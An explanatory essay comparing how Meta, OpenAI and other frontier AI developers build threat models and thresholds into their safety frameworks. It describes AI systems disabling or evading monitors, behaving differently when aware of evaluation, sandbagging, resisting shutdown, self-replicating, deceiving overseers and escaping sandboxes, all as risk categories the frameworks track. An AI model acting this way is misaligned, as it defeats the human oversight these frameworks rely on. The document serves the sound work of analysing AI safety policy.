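# How Frontier AI Developers' Safety Frameworks State Their Threat Models

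## What a threat model is and why safety frameworks need one

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states in advance how capable or risky a model may become before the developer must protect it better, hold it back or stop work on it. These policies cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks address a narrow set of very severe harms, such as weapons that kill on a large scale or attacks on critical infrastructure. The companies' other rules cover lesser harms.

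Each level in a framework is based on a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could contribute to a harm: who acts, what the model adds, which steps follow and what results. Developers adopted threat modelling from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes it as a systematic way of anticipating how hostile actors might use frontier AI and mapping their routes to a harmful outcome. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines threat models more briefly as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Unlike the Forum's description, which assumes a hostile actor, this definition can also cover a model that does damage without anyone asking it to.

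A developer could set its levels without a threat model by picking a test score and promising caution above it, but it would not have stated how that score relates to a harm. Anthropic's first policy came close to this. It required stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded that rule to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats.

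Other dangerous industries rely on their accident records. An aviation regulator can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because engineers know how aircraft fail and have data on how often. Developers of frontier AI have almost no such data. Most of the harms have never happened, a general-purpose model has no single use to examine, and human adversaries change tactics when a defence works. Developers therefore have to rely on a reasoned account of what could happen for much of what other industries learn from statistics.

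The threat model also determines which safeguards make sense. If the danger comes from many users tricking a public chatbot, protecting the AI model's files from a rogue employee does little to reduce it.

### The parts of a threat model

The threat actor is the person, group, state or AI system whose actions cause the harm. Frameworks usually grade human actors by skill and resources. Anthropic, for instance, separates people with an undergraduate science degree from a "well-resourced team", meaning roughly a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. The grading matters because a model that can guide a beginner through known procedures may be no help to an expert.

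Uplift is how much the model improves an actor's chance, speed or cost of causing the harm. Most frameworks qualify the word with an adjective, such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief on biological risks, acknowledges that these adjectives leave the decision to each developer's judgement and make companies hard to compare.

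Developers measure uplift against a baseline, which is the tools and knowledge they assume the actor has without the model. Some developers fix the baseline at a date. In the 2025 texts that the Forum compared, OpenAI used the tools of 2021 and Anthropic used the online resources of 2023. Others, including Amazon, compare a new model with what is publicly available now.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that five models appear in succession and each makes a crime 10 per cent easier than the one before. No model looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth makes the crime about 61 per cent easier than it was at the start (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Measuring against a fixed date avoids this, but a careful developer may then end up withholding abilities that anyone can already get from a less careful one.

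A harm pathway is the series of steps that leads from access to the model to the harm, and a threat scenario describes one course of events along it. Because a pathway is only as easy as its hardest step, a model can be very informative and still leave an attacker unable to cause the harm. In biology, for example, the Frontier Model Forum points out that good advice does not by itself give anyone a laboratory or the dangerous materials.

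The last part of a threat model is the harm and its size. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers share no numerical definition of a catastrophe. It offers the UK's National Risk Register as a reference point, which classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic declines to give a figure and refers to "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", which appears to be a much higher bar. Two developers can therefore both promise to prevent catastrophe but mean events of very different sizes.

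Size alone does not bring a harm into a framework. The Frontier Model Forum also looks for a real addition to what existing tools allow, a credible route to the harm, and effects so fast or so hard to reverse that a response afterwards would come too late. Its members' frameworks have converged on three fields:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the frameworks abbreviate to CBRN;
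- advanced cyberattacks;
- dangerous autonomous behaviour by AI systems themselves.

The last of these has no historical precedent. It includes loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system. It also includes AI research automation, in which AI systems improve AI systems with little or no human labour. This automation doesn't injure anyone directly, but it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them.

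### From a harm to a threshold

An invented example, large-scale fraud, shows how the parts fit together. All the figures in it are made up.

The harm is $20 billion lost to fraud within one year. In the scenario, gangs of twelve people with ordinary computer skills pose as friends or bank staff, win a victim's trust over several weeks and ask for money. Each gang has to find targets, keep up the conversations, obtain the payment and move the money beyond the banks' reach.

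Without an AI model, labour limits the gang. If each member can sustain 20 conversations a month, the gang manages 240. If 2 per cent of the targets pay $5,000 each, it takes in about $24,000 a month, or $288,000 a year. If a model holds the conversations instead, the gang can run 100,000 a month. At the same success rate, it takes in $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, and about 167 such gangs would produce the $20 billion loss. But the model does little to help with the final step. If banks block nine transfers in ten, each gang keeps $12 million a year, and it takes nearly 1,700 gangs to cause the same loss. The scenario's credibility therefore depends partly on banks, over which the developer has no influence.

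By this calculation, the ability that matters is keeping up a convincing, personal deception for several weeks without human help. General fluency is not enough, and hacking skill is irrelevant.

To test this, the developer recruits people with no experience of fraud and gives half the model and the other half only tools available in 2023. Volunteers who know about the experiment act as the targets and use play money. The developer then counts how many conversations each participant can sustain and how many targets pay. Researchers call this comparison an uplift study.

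A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the framework requires a response. In the scenario, the model multiplied the number of conversations by about 400. The developer might therefore set the threshold at a hundredfold increase over the 2023 tools, with no fall in the success rate, so that safeguards are ready before a model reaches the dangerous level.

Each link in the chain can fail separately. The volunteers may be warier than real victims, or the gangs may prefer a method the developer never considered. A reader who is given only the threshold cannot check for either problem.

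### Outcomes first or capabilities first

The fraud example began with a harm and worked back. An outcome-led framework does the same, first listing the harms to prevent and then deriving the scenarios and capabilities behind them. Meta's February 2025 framework is the main example. Other frameworks start with what models can do, or may soon do, and trace the harms that could result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts from three "Tracked Categories" of capability, one of which is biological and chemical. A capability category is an area of model ability under which a framework groups its thresholds.

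Where a developer starts affects what it is likely to find. A developer that starts from fraud losses will think of forged identity papers and cloned voices as well as long conversations. If it starts instead from a model's ability to sustain long conversations, it will think of fraud, but perhaps also of a foreign intelligence service recruiting informants.

A threat model that starts from outcomes stays relevant as capabilities change, because a $20 billion fraud wave would be harmful whatever next year's models can do. It also avoids labelling a useful skill as suspect in itself. However, it covers only the scenarios that somebody wrote down, and realistic ones are hard to write. Capabilities are easier to measure, but one can learn little from a score about who will use the model or what obstacles they will face. The Frontier Model Forum holds that effective threat modelling combines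 both approaches. The published frameworks nevertheless tend to show one more clearly than the other, which affects how much of the reasoning an outsider can follow.

### Four kinds of threshold

Developers can set thresholds for things other than capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold, and the fraud example can illustrate each.

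A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For example, every model above a certain amount might undergo fraud testing. Training compute is easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But the threshold would miss a small model that specialises in deception, while large, harmless models would take up testing capacity. The Forum regards compute as a first filter at best.

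A risk threshold limits the estimated danger itself, usually stated as a probability and a size of harm. For example, a developer might rule out releasing a model if the chance that it adds $20 billion to annual fraud losses exceeds one in a thousand. This kind of threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, and somebody has to justify accepting a one-in-a-thousand chance.

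Capability thresholds, such as the hundredfold increase above, are the most common kind. They track danger better than computation does and are easier to measure than risk, but they leave out the setting in which people will use the model.

With an outcome-based threshold, the developer defines an intolerable result and the scenarios that lead to it, then assesses whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. For fraud, the developer would assess whether the gangs could reach the $20 billion with the model but not without it. The Forum cites Meta for this approach.

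The threat model matters for all four, though not equally. An outcome-based threshold can't be written until someone has described the scenario, whereas a compute threshold can operate for years without a threat model.

A developer can still release a model that crosses a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum describes a second decision, in which the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the fraud case, the developer might verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that hold thousands of similar conversations. Neither measure works once people can download the model and run it on their own machines, so the same capability can be acceptable in a model the developer hosts but not in one people can download.

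Developers usually record such judgements in a system card, the report they publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some call it a model card or a preparedness report. Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has also issued periodic reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists "Threat modeling is sufficient" among the claims in its argument about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. The argument needs that claim because showing that every listed pathway is safe does not rule out harm through a pathway missing from the list.

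### First versions and later ones

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later, and Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024.

That month the AI Summit in Seoul produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that, through these commitments, governments and industry recognised the importance of safety frameworks. Only a few companies had such frameworks before then. By mid-2025, more than a dozen leading developers had signed the commitments and published their own frameworks.

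| Developer | Framework | First version | Latest version, or version in force at the date shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2, of 15 April 2025; still in use on 1 September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 2.0, in force in May 2025 |
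| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Framework of February 2025, in force in May 2025 |

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta were current when the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biological thresholds, but may not be now. Anthropic has revised its framework most often, with nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's stock-market filing, says that Anthropic is considering another update, meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

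OpenAI is also rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, after the company's Astra model had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met that threshold, still using the April 2025 version of the framework. The company had by then published a separate document on its legal duties in California and the European Union, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

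## Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced its February 2025 framework with a second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, completing the kind of rewrite that OpenAI has begun. Meta still starts from the harms it wants to prevent and works back to what a model would have to do to cause them. It lists eight catastrophic outcomes in three fields: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

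### From an outcome to a risk threshold

Meta derives its threat scenarios from catastrophic outcomes, which it defines as large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harms that could plausibly result directly from access to frontier AI. Its staff hold workshops on how each outcome could come about, including outside experts where Meta thinks it appropriate. A route that might be sufficient to produce the outcome becomes a threat scenario.

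Meta then works out what a model would have to contribute to each scenario. Most of these contributions are enabling capabilities, which are abilities the scenario requires. The 2026 version adds propensities, a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways when it could do otherwise. To estimate the upper limit of the risk, Meta tests for both before adding safeguards and gives the model helpful tools and software.

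The results place the model at one of three levels, which Meta calls risk thresholds although none of them states a probability:

- moderate or lower, if the model could not substantially contribute to any scenario;
- high, if deploying the model could substantially contribute to one;
- critical, if merely continuing to develop the model could do so, or if deploying it could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard would remove the risk in the planned setting.

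A model contributes substantially to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor". Meta doesn't quantify either phrase. A single scenario is enough to raise the rating. Before deploying a model rated high or critical, Meta has to add safeguards and confirm that they reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

### The four inclusion criteria

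An outcome must meet four criteria to enter the framework. One is that it must be plausible, which means that Meta can trace a causal pathway to it and define at least one scenario along the way that testers can simulate. This excludes harms that people fear but cannot break down into steps, and harms that they can describe but don't know how to simulate. Whether an outcome counts as plausible therefore depends partly on the state of testing.

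The outcome must also be catastrophic. Meta addresses lesser harms under its other policies, but it does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money that would make an outcome catastrophic.

Meta's "net new" criterion excludes harms that people can already cause. An outcome fails it if the same kind of actor could cause the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with ordinary tools. In 2025, Meta compared the outcome with what existing tools allowed, and those tools could include AI models already on the market. A harm could therefore have dropped out of the framework simply because enough models made it possible. The 2026 wording fixes this by comparing with a world "without access to general-purpose AI". However, Meta's glossary still allows the control group in an uplift study to use existing AI models. Such a study measures only what the newest model adds, so risk creep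 can go unnoticed.

Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or have no feasible way to put it right. Meta leaves gradual and partly repairable harms to its other safety processes. Large-scale fraud is on the list but fits this criterion poorly, because its losses build up victim by victim and banks can recover some of the money.

### The eight outcomes

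Meta publishes twelve scenarios for its eight outcomes but withholds the detailed steps within them.

| Outcome | What happens in the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss becomes much cheaper or easier | AI helps attackers compromise an organisation with typical security |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical, previously unknown flaws in popular software, with losses on the same scale | AI finds and exploits flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find |
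| Cyber 3: large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams | AI automates work such as choosing victims, winning their trust and moving the money |
| CB 1: known medium-impact chemical or biological weapons come within reach of people with low or moderate skill | Small groups master complex laboratory work or make a weak attack more damaging |
| CB 2: high-impact weapons equivalent to known agents come within reach of highly skilled actors | A well-resourced group produces such an agent at scale or upgrades a lesser one |
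| CB 3: highly skilled actors develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | A group with extensive resources speeds up development |
| Loss of Control 1: people can no longer evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment | AI development outpaces testing, or behaviour in tests stops predicting behaviour in use |
| Loss of Control 2: people can no longer monitor an AI system in operation | The system disables its monitors or evades them |

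Meta grades the chemical and biological outcomes by the skill of the people involved, but in all three cyber scenarios, the model has to help attackers achieve their aim for significantly less money or time than they would need without frontier AI. It doesn't have to do anything that human experts could not.

### One cyber outcome from start to finish

In the scenario for Cyber 1, attackers use an AI system to break into an organisation, move through its network and find what is valuable. They then steal it or hold it to ransom. Meta names four abilities that would help them:

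- running an intrusion from start to finish without setting off alarms;
- writing personalised phishing messages in bulk;
- creating malware that common defences miss;
- mapping complex networks much faster than a professional can.

Testing begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. Each challenge has a single target and minimal defences, and can be solved in a few steps. The model gets no hints. The challenges fall into categories such as cryptography and web security. If the model scores below 75 per cent pass@10 in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and does not require harder tests.

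Pass@10 is the probability that a model solves a challenge at least once in ten independent attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10. A model that succeeds on 13 per cent of its attempts has a pass@10 of about 75 per cent (1 − 0.87^10 ≈ 0.75). This generous measure suits a first screening because attackers can also retry, and a model that fails a simple challenge ten times is unlikely to succeed against a real network.

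The average score over a set of challenges rises more slowly with repeated attempts, because some challenges are much harder than others. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the first model that the company assessed under version 2 and gives its results on Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from past competitions. The model scored 65.4 per cent with one attempt and 79.0 per cent with ten. It solved 33 challenges at least once and never solved the other seven. If every challenge had been equally hard for the model, ten attempts would have raised its score to nearly 100 per cent.

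If a model scores 75 per cent or more in any one category, Meta puts it through more realistic tests. (Meta's sentence is garbled, but this is the only sensible reading given the rules around it.) Until those tests are complete, Meta provisionally rates the model high and does not deploy it. For Cyber 1, the model has to break into a network of several computers with standard defences, gain wider access and reach an objective. Meta's example of a high result is a model that completes at least one such challenge within ten attempts without triggering an alert.

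Muse Spark cleared the first stage in April 2026 but completed none of the ten multi-computer attacks. It solved 19 of 27 single-step tasks but could not combine those skills into an operation, so Meta rated its cyber risk moderate. Irregular, which built the attack scenarios, agreed, reporting in *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model sometimes got into a system but did not consistently get further.

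The next model, Muse Spark 1.1, did better. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives it a score of 97.0 per cent pass@10 on Cybench. The model gained a foothold in six of the ten attack scenarios, up from three, and completed one of them, once in 20 attempts. For that scenario, pass@10 is 50 per cent, because ten attempts drawn at random from the 20 would include the successful one half the time. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a high rating, so it adopted one as a precaution. It then added safeguards, judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, and released the model to outside developers as well as in its own assistant.

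### Why the loss-of-control outcomes name failed controls

Meta uses the term "loss of control" only where people have no feasible way to regain control and the AI system could significantly affect the world. The two outcomes it lists under this heading differ from the other six because the developer has lost a protection, the ability to evaluate or monitor its models, but no one has been harmed yet.

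Meta gives several reasons for stopping at this earlier point. Its threat modelling found that many routes to catastrophe involve the same few controls failing, so protecting those controls guards against many scenarios, including some nobody has thought of. The final harms are much harder to list because many are unforeseeable and their timing is unknown. The controls already exist, and testers can examine whether they would hold for a given model.

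Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if an AI system stopped performing as intended, and it considers indefinite good behavior from such a system unrealistic. But a company might notice a monitoring failure and repair it within a day, in which case the outcome would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Meta's definition partly addresses this by covering only cases where people cannot feasibly regain control, though the wording of the two outcomes does not repeat that condition.

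Testing again has two stages. Meta first checks for basic abilities, such as consistently completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. If a model has any of these abilities, Meta tests it on more realistic tasks, including the work of a senior research engineer.

Ability is only part of the danger here, because no human attacker has to decide to use it, so Meta also measures propensities. Its illustrative limits are a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on a test of agentic misalignment, which covers behaviour such as resisting being switched off. In April, Meta reported that Muse Spark scored 89.1 per cent on MASK and 47.7 per cent on the misalignment test, only just within the limit. On the misalignment test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would have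 failed with 51.4 per cent. Meta's later Muse Spark 1.1 scored 1.1 per cent. The misalignment limit is therefore much looser than what several leading models already achieve.

Muse Spark's evaluation was also an early test of one of the scenarios, Loss of Control 1. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model showed more awareness of being evaluated than any other it had examined. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the launch. Meta rated the loss-of-control risk moderate or lower, but acknowledged that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out a model sophisticated enough to control its own results.

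### Emerging outcomes

Meta keeps a separate list of outcomes that may be catastrophic but cannot yet be tested for rigorously. These outcomes do not affect a model's rating.

Nuclear and radiological weapons are on this list because Meta regards access to materials as the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and the expert information a model could supply would not remove that obstacle. Meta is still consulting specialists on whether to test for these risks.

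Physical autonomy covers AI systems that control machines. Meta's sample outcome is large-scale death, injury or destruction, and its sample scenario is a swarm of commercial drones that a person sets on a target and leaves unsupervised. Meta also mentions power grids and water treatment plants. It has sketched a first test in which a model must fly a simulated drone from down the street into a house and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model failed in a simple simulation, Meta might conclude that it would also fail in the real world.

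The list also includes two more controls that could fail. People could lose the capacity to understand and override AI decisions as they come to depend on AI systems, or a system could get beyond the boundaries its developer set. Meta notes that the loss of human oversight could be gradual. To move that outcome into the main list, Meta would have to show that nobody could feasibly reverse the loss.

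### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The thresholds changed in both what triggers them and what Meta does in response.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Stop development" | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: "Develop with Mitigations" |
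| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it: "Do not release" | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | The model gives no significant uplift: "Release" | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario: "Deploy" |

Changing "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" widens the set of models the framework can cover. Under the old definition in Meta (2025), a model was critical only if a scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies had equally capable models, either of which could carry out the Cyber 1 attack, neither model would have been critical, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. Under the new wording, both could be material factors. The change matters most for a developer behind the leaders, as Meta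 was in July 2026, when it placed Muse Spark 1.1 in the middle of the field at finding software flaws. The effect is less clear at the high level, because Meta never quantified "significant uplift" either.

Several other changes widen the net:

- Meta added loss of control as a field.
- It now covers any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as well as models likely to be more capable in a listed field than Meta's existing ones. The 2025 glossary covered only models that exceeded the most advanced ones.
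- The target in Cyber 1 used to be a fully patched organisation with state-of-the-art protection. It is now one with typical security, which a weaker model could break into.

However, Meta has narrowed Cyber 1 and Cyber 2. In 2025, they required only a technical feat, but now the attack must also cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss.

Meta's response to critical risk became looser, but by less than the labels suggest. In 2025, Meta promised to pause development of a critical model while it investigated, and to resume only after identifying adequate safeguards. It also limited access to a small number of experts. In 2026, Meta promises to continue only if validated safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Both versions allow work to continue once safeguards are good enough, but the 2026 version drops the explicit pause and the strict limit on access. The change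 at the high level is also smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version already called for reducing the risk to moderate.

Meta also removed a way to downgrade a model from critical to high. Under the 2025 rules, if a model could carry out a scenario but other barriers still stood in the way of the catastrophe, Meta could add those barriers to the framework as new scenarios and then downgrade the model.

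How much the looser response matters depends on what counts as a sufficient safeguard. As an illustration, Meta would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80 per cent of the requests in BioTIER, a test built around information that could help someone develop biological weapons. When testers apply a typical set of attacks, the requirement falls to 40 per cent, so a model could meet the standard even if attacks succeeded on 60 per cent of the dangerous requests. Meta may set stricter limits for more capable models, and Muse Spark scored 98.0 per cent without attacks. But the published minimum is low, and Meta is relying on these figures while no longer promising to stop.

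Meta said in its announcement that the new version "strengthens the standards and safeguards for our most capable models". That is a fair description of the wider triggers, but not of the rules for what happens once a trigger is met.

### Whether outcomes are more stable than capabilities

Meta's main argument for starting from outcomes is that they stay relevant longer than particular capabilities do. In 2025, Meta added that this approach would keep it from treating a useful skill as dangerous in itself, and would let it focus on the most urgent risks rather than theoretical ones.

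Meta's revisions only partly support the claim about stability. The three chemical and biological outcomes hardly changed in 14 months, apart from the addition of chemical weapons to CB 2, but Meta rewrote all three cyber outcomes. In 2025, Cyber 1 was the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which is a capability rather than a harm. The 2026 version names casualties and financial loss. The earlier list may have needed revision because part of it described capabilities.

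Meta arguably still decides by measuring capabilities. A 75 per cent score on hacking puzzles is a capability score like any other developer's, and in July Meta wrote that it defines high risk "in terms of model capabilities". Such tests also quickly stop distinguishing between strong models. Meta's models scored 79 per cent on Cybench in the April report and 97 per cent in the July report, close to the maximum.

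The objection is hardest to answer for Cyber 3, the fraud outcome. Meta lists two abilities for it: moving money through chains of accounts and running tens of thousands of false accounts. In July, Meta instead tested whether the model could persuade a sceptical simulated victim to take a step such as clicking a link or installing software. Meta concedes that this ability is not what most directly limits the scale of fraud today.

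In Meta's defence, nobody can test a catastrophe directly, so every developer has to measure something short of it. Starting from an outcome affects which abilities Meta measures and how it interprets the scores. Muse Spark cleared the puzzle threshold in April and solved most of the single-step tasks. It would have counted as dangerous under a threshold based on those skills, but the scenario requires a complete attack, which the model could not carry out. When a test becomes too easy to be informative, Meta can also replace it with a harder one without changing the outcome.

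Meta also looks at more than capabilities. It tests each model in the form it plans to release, so testing a model that anyone can download must also include further training designed to bring out its most dangerous abilities. It uses propensity tests too. The University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes one, PropensityBench, which gives a model simulated access to risky tools and records whether the model uses them. Muse Spark used them less readily than other leading models. These replies are convincing for Cyber 1, where the final tests closely resemble the scenario, but they will not be convincing for Cyber 3 until Meta tests the abilities it has identified as the ones that matter.

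## OpenAI's capability categories

OpenAI organises its Preparedness Framework by what models can do, whereas Meta organises its framework by harms. But OpenAI chooses which capabilities to track by the harm they could lead to, using criteria that closely resemble Meta's. OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, two months after Meta's first version, and credits Meta's framework in a footnote as a partial source for its criteria.

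### The five criteria

OpenAI measures the abilities in its Tracked Categories before it releases a model, and prepares safeguards for the point at which a model crosses a threshold. An ability belongs in a Tracked Category if it creates a risk that is:

- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to a severe harm;
- measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm;
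- severe: at least one plausible threat model in the field ends in severe harm;
- net new: the same actor could not cause the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI;
- instantaneous or irremediable: the same test as Meta's.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The hypothetical $20 billion fraud wave described earlier would fall well below it. Meta's equivalent criterion, "catastrophic", has no figures, so outsiders can check OpenAI's choice of categories against a numerical threshold but not Meta's.

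Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but its "plausible" criterion includes much of the same requirement because testers must be able to simulate the scenario. OpenAI's "net new" criterion excluded frontier AI from the comparison in April 2025, a year before Meta corrected its own wording.

However, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

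The two companies also apply their criteria to different things. Meta assesses each outcome separately and excludes any that fail, whereas OpenAI assesses a whole field of ability and includes the field if it has even one severe threat model. Cybersecurity qualifies even though most cyberattacks cause far less than hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Readers can infer from its inclusion that OpenAI has a severe scenario in mind, but they can't infer which scenario it is.

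### Tracked and Research Categories

Three fields meet all five criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (OpenAI's name for AI research automation). OpenAI maintains a threat model for each. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models.

Five other fields are Research Categories, which OpenAI thinks could contribute to severe harm but which do not meet the criteria:

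- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives on its own, copies itself, resists shutdown and acquires resources;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting weaknesses in safety code;
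- nuclear and radiological capabilities.

Some of OpenAI's Research Categories need more threat modelling before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others cover capabilities that do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards OpenAI relies on elsewhere. None has a High or Critical threshold. OpenAI promises to develop the threat models and tests further, and lists only a "potential response" for each category. The potential response to sandbagging is to assume that the model is more capable than it appears in tests, and the one for autonomous replication is to make it a Tracked Category.

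### The cybersecurity entry

For every Tracked Category, OpenAI publishes a table that lists each capability threshold with the associated risk of severe harm and the required safeguards. High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity entry refers to exploits, which are techniques or pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw, and zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

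| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | With tools but no human intervention, the model creates working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or, given only a broad goal, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
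| Associated risk | More attacks, and more automated ones, may upset the balance between attack and defence; a model that can also act alone for long periods could get past OpenAI's own controls | One actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself; defenders cannot predict new methods |
| Safeguards | Security controls and protections against misuse; protections against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

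A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend.

The entry is fairly precise about what the model adds but describes little of the rest of the harm pathway. It does not describe the attackers at the High level, and at the Critical level it specifies only that they act unilaterally. It sets no baseline of existing tools and does not explain how a working exploit leads to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The description of the High risk stops at an upset balance between attack and defence, and the description of the Critical risk names targets but not what an attacker would do once inside them. Meta's Cyber 1 scenario is also short, but it describes the attack from the break-in to theft or extortion.

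OpenAI gives more detail for biology. In its High threshold, it specifies the actor as someone with a basic technical background and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. It also describes tests covering five stages, from the idea for a weapon to its release.

The most complete cyber pathway in the entry involves no human attacker. A model with long-range autonomy gets past its sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it runs) or its monitoring, and OpenAI can then no longer track or reduce any of the other risks. This resembles Meta's second loss-of-control outcome, in which a system evades its monitors, but OpenAI lists it under cybersecurity.

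OpenAI does not publish a score that marks either threshold. It sets "indicative thresholds" for automated tests in advance, and experts can follow up with "deep dives". The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Meta's figure of 75 per cent on hacking puzzles is crude, but outsiders can use it to tell when the next step is due.

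A critique of version 2, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, describes the High cyber threshold as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. It also objects to the word "automating", because AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it replaces them. This objection has force, since a model that made a criminal gang ten times faster but still needed people at every stage might not count as automating anything. OpenAI could reply that such a model still meets the broader phrase at the start of the threshold, "removes existing bottlenecks", but the framework does not make clear which reading applies.

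### Changes since the December 2023 beta

The beta version had four categories and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI rearranged the categories in 2025.

| December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked Category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical capabilities: Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological capabilities: Research Category |
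| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement: Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation: Research Categories |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |

Under the beta, OpenAI could release a model if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing it if the risk was high or lower. The low and medium levels therefore led to the same decision. OpenAI removed both in version 2 because they had played no part in how it ran the process. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the two remaining levels as clear thresholds, each tied to specific commitments.

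That simplification removed some of the published reasoning from version 2, including the beta's list of key cyber tasks. The beta's medium cyber level applied to a model that made operators much faster at these tasks, for example more than twice as fast. The tasks were turning a known flaw into an attack, breaking into a system without seeing its code, moving through a network, finding valuable information, staying undetected and reacting to defenders. The list was close to a harm pathway, and the level covered human hackers who work much faster with a model's help.

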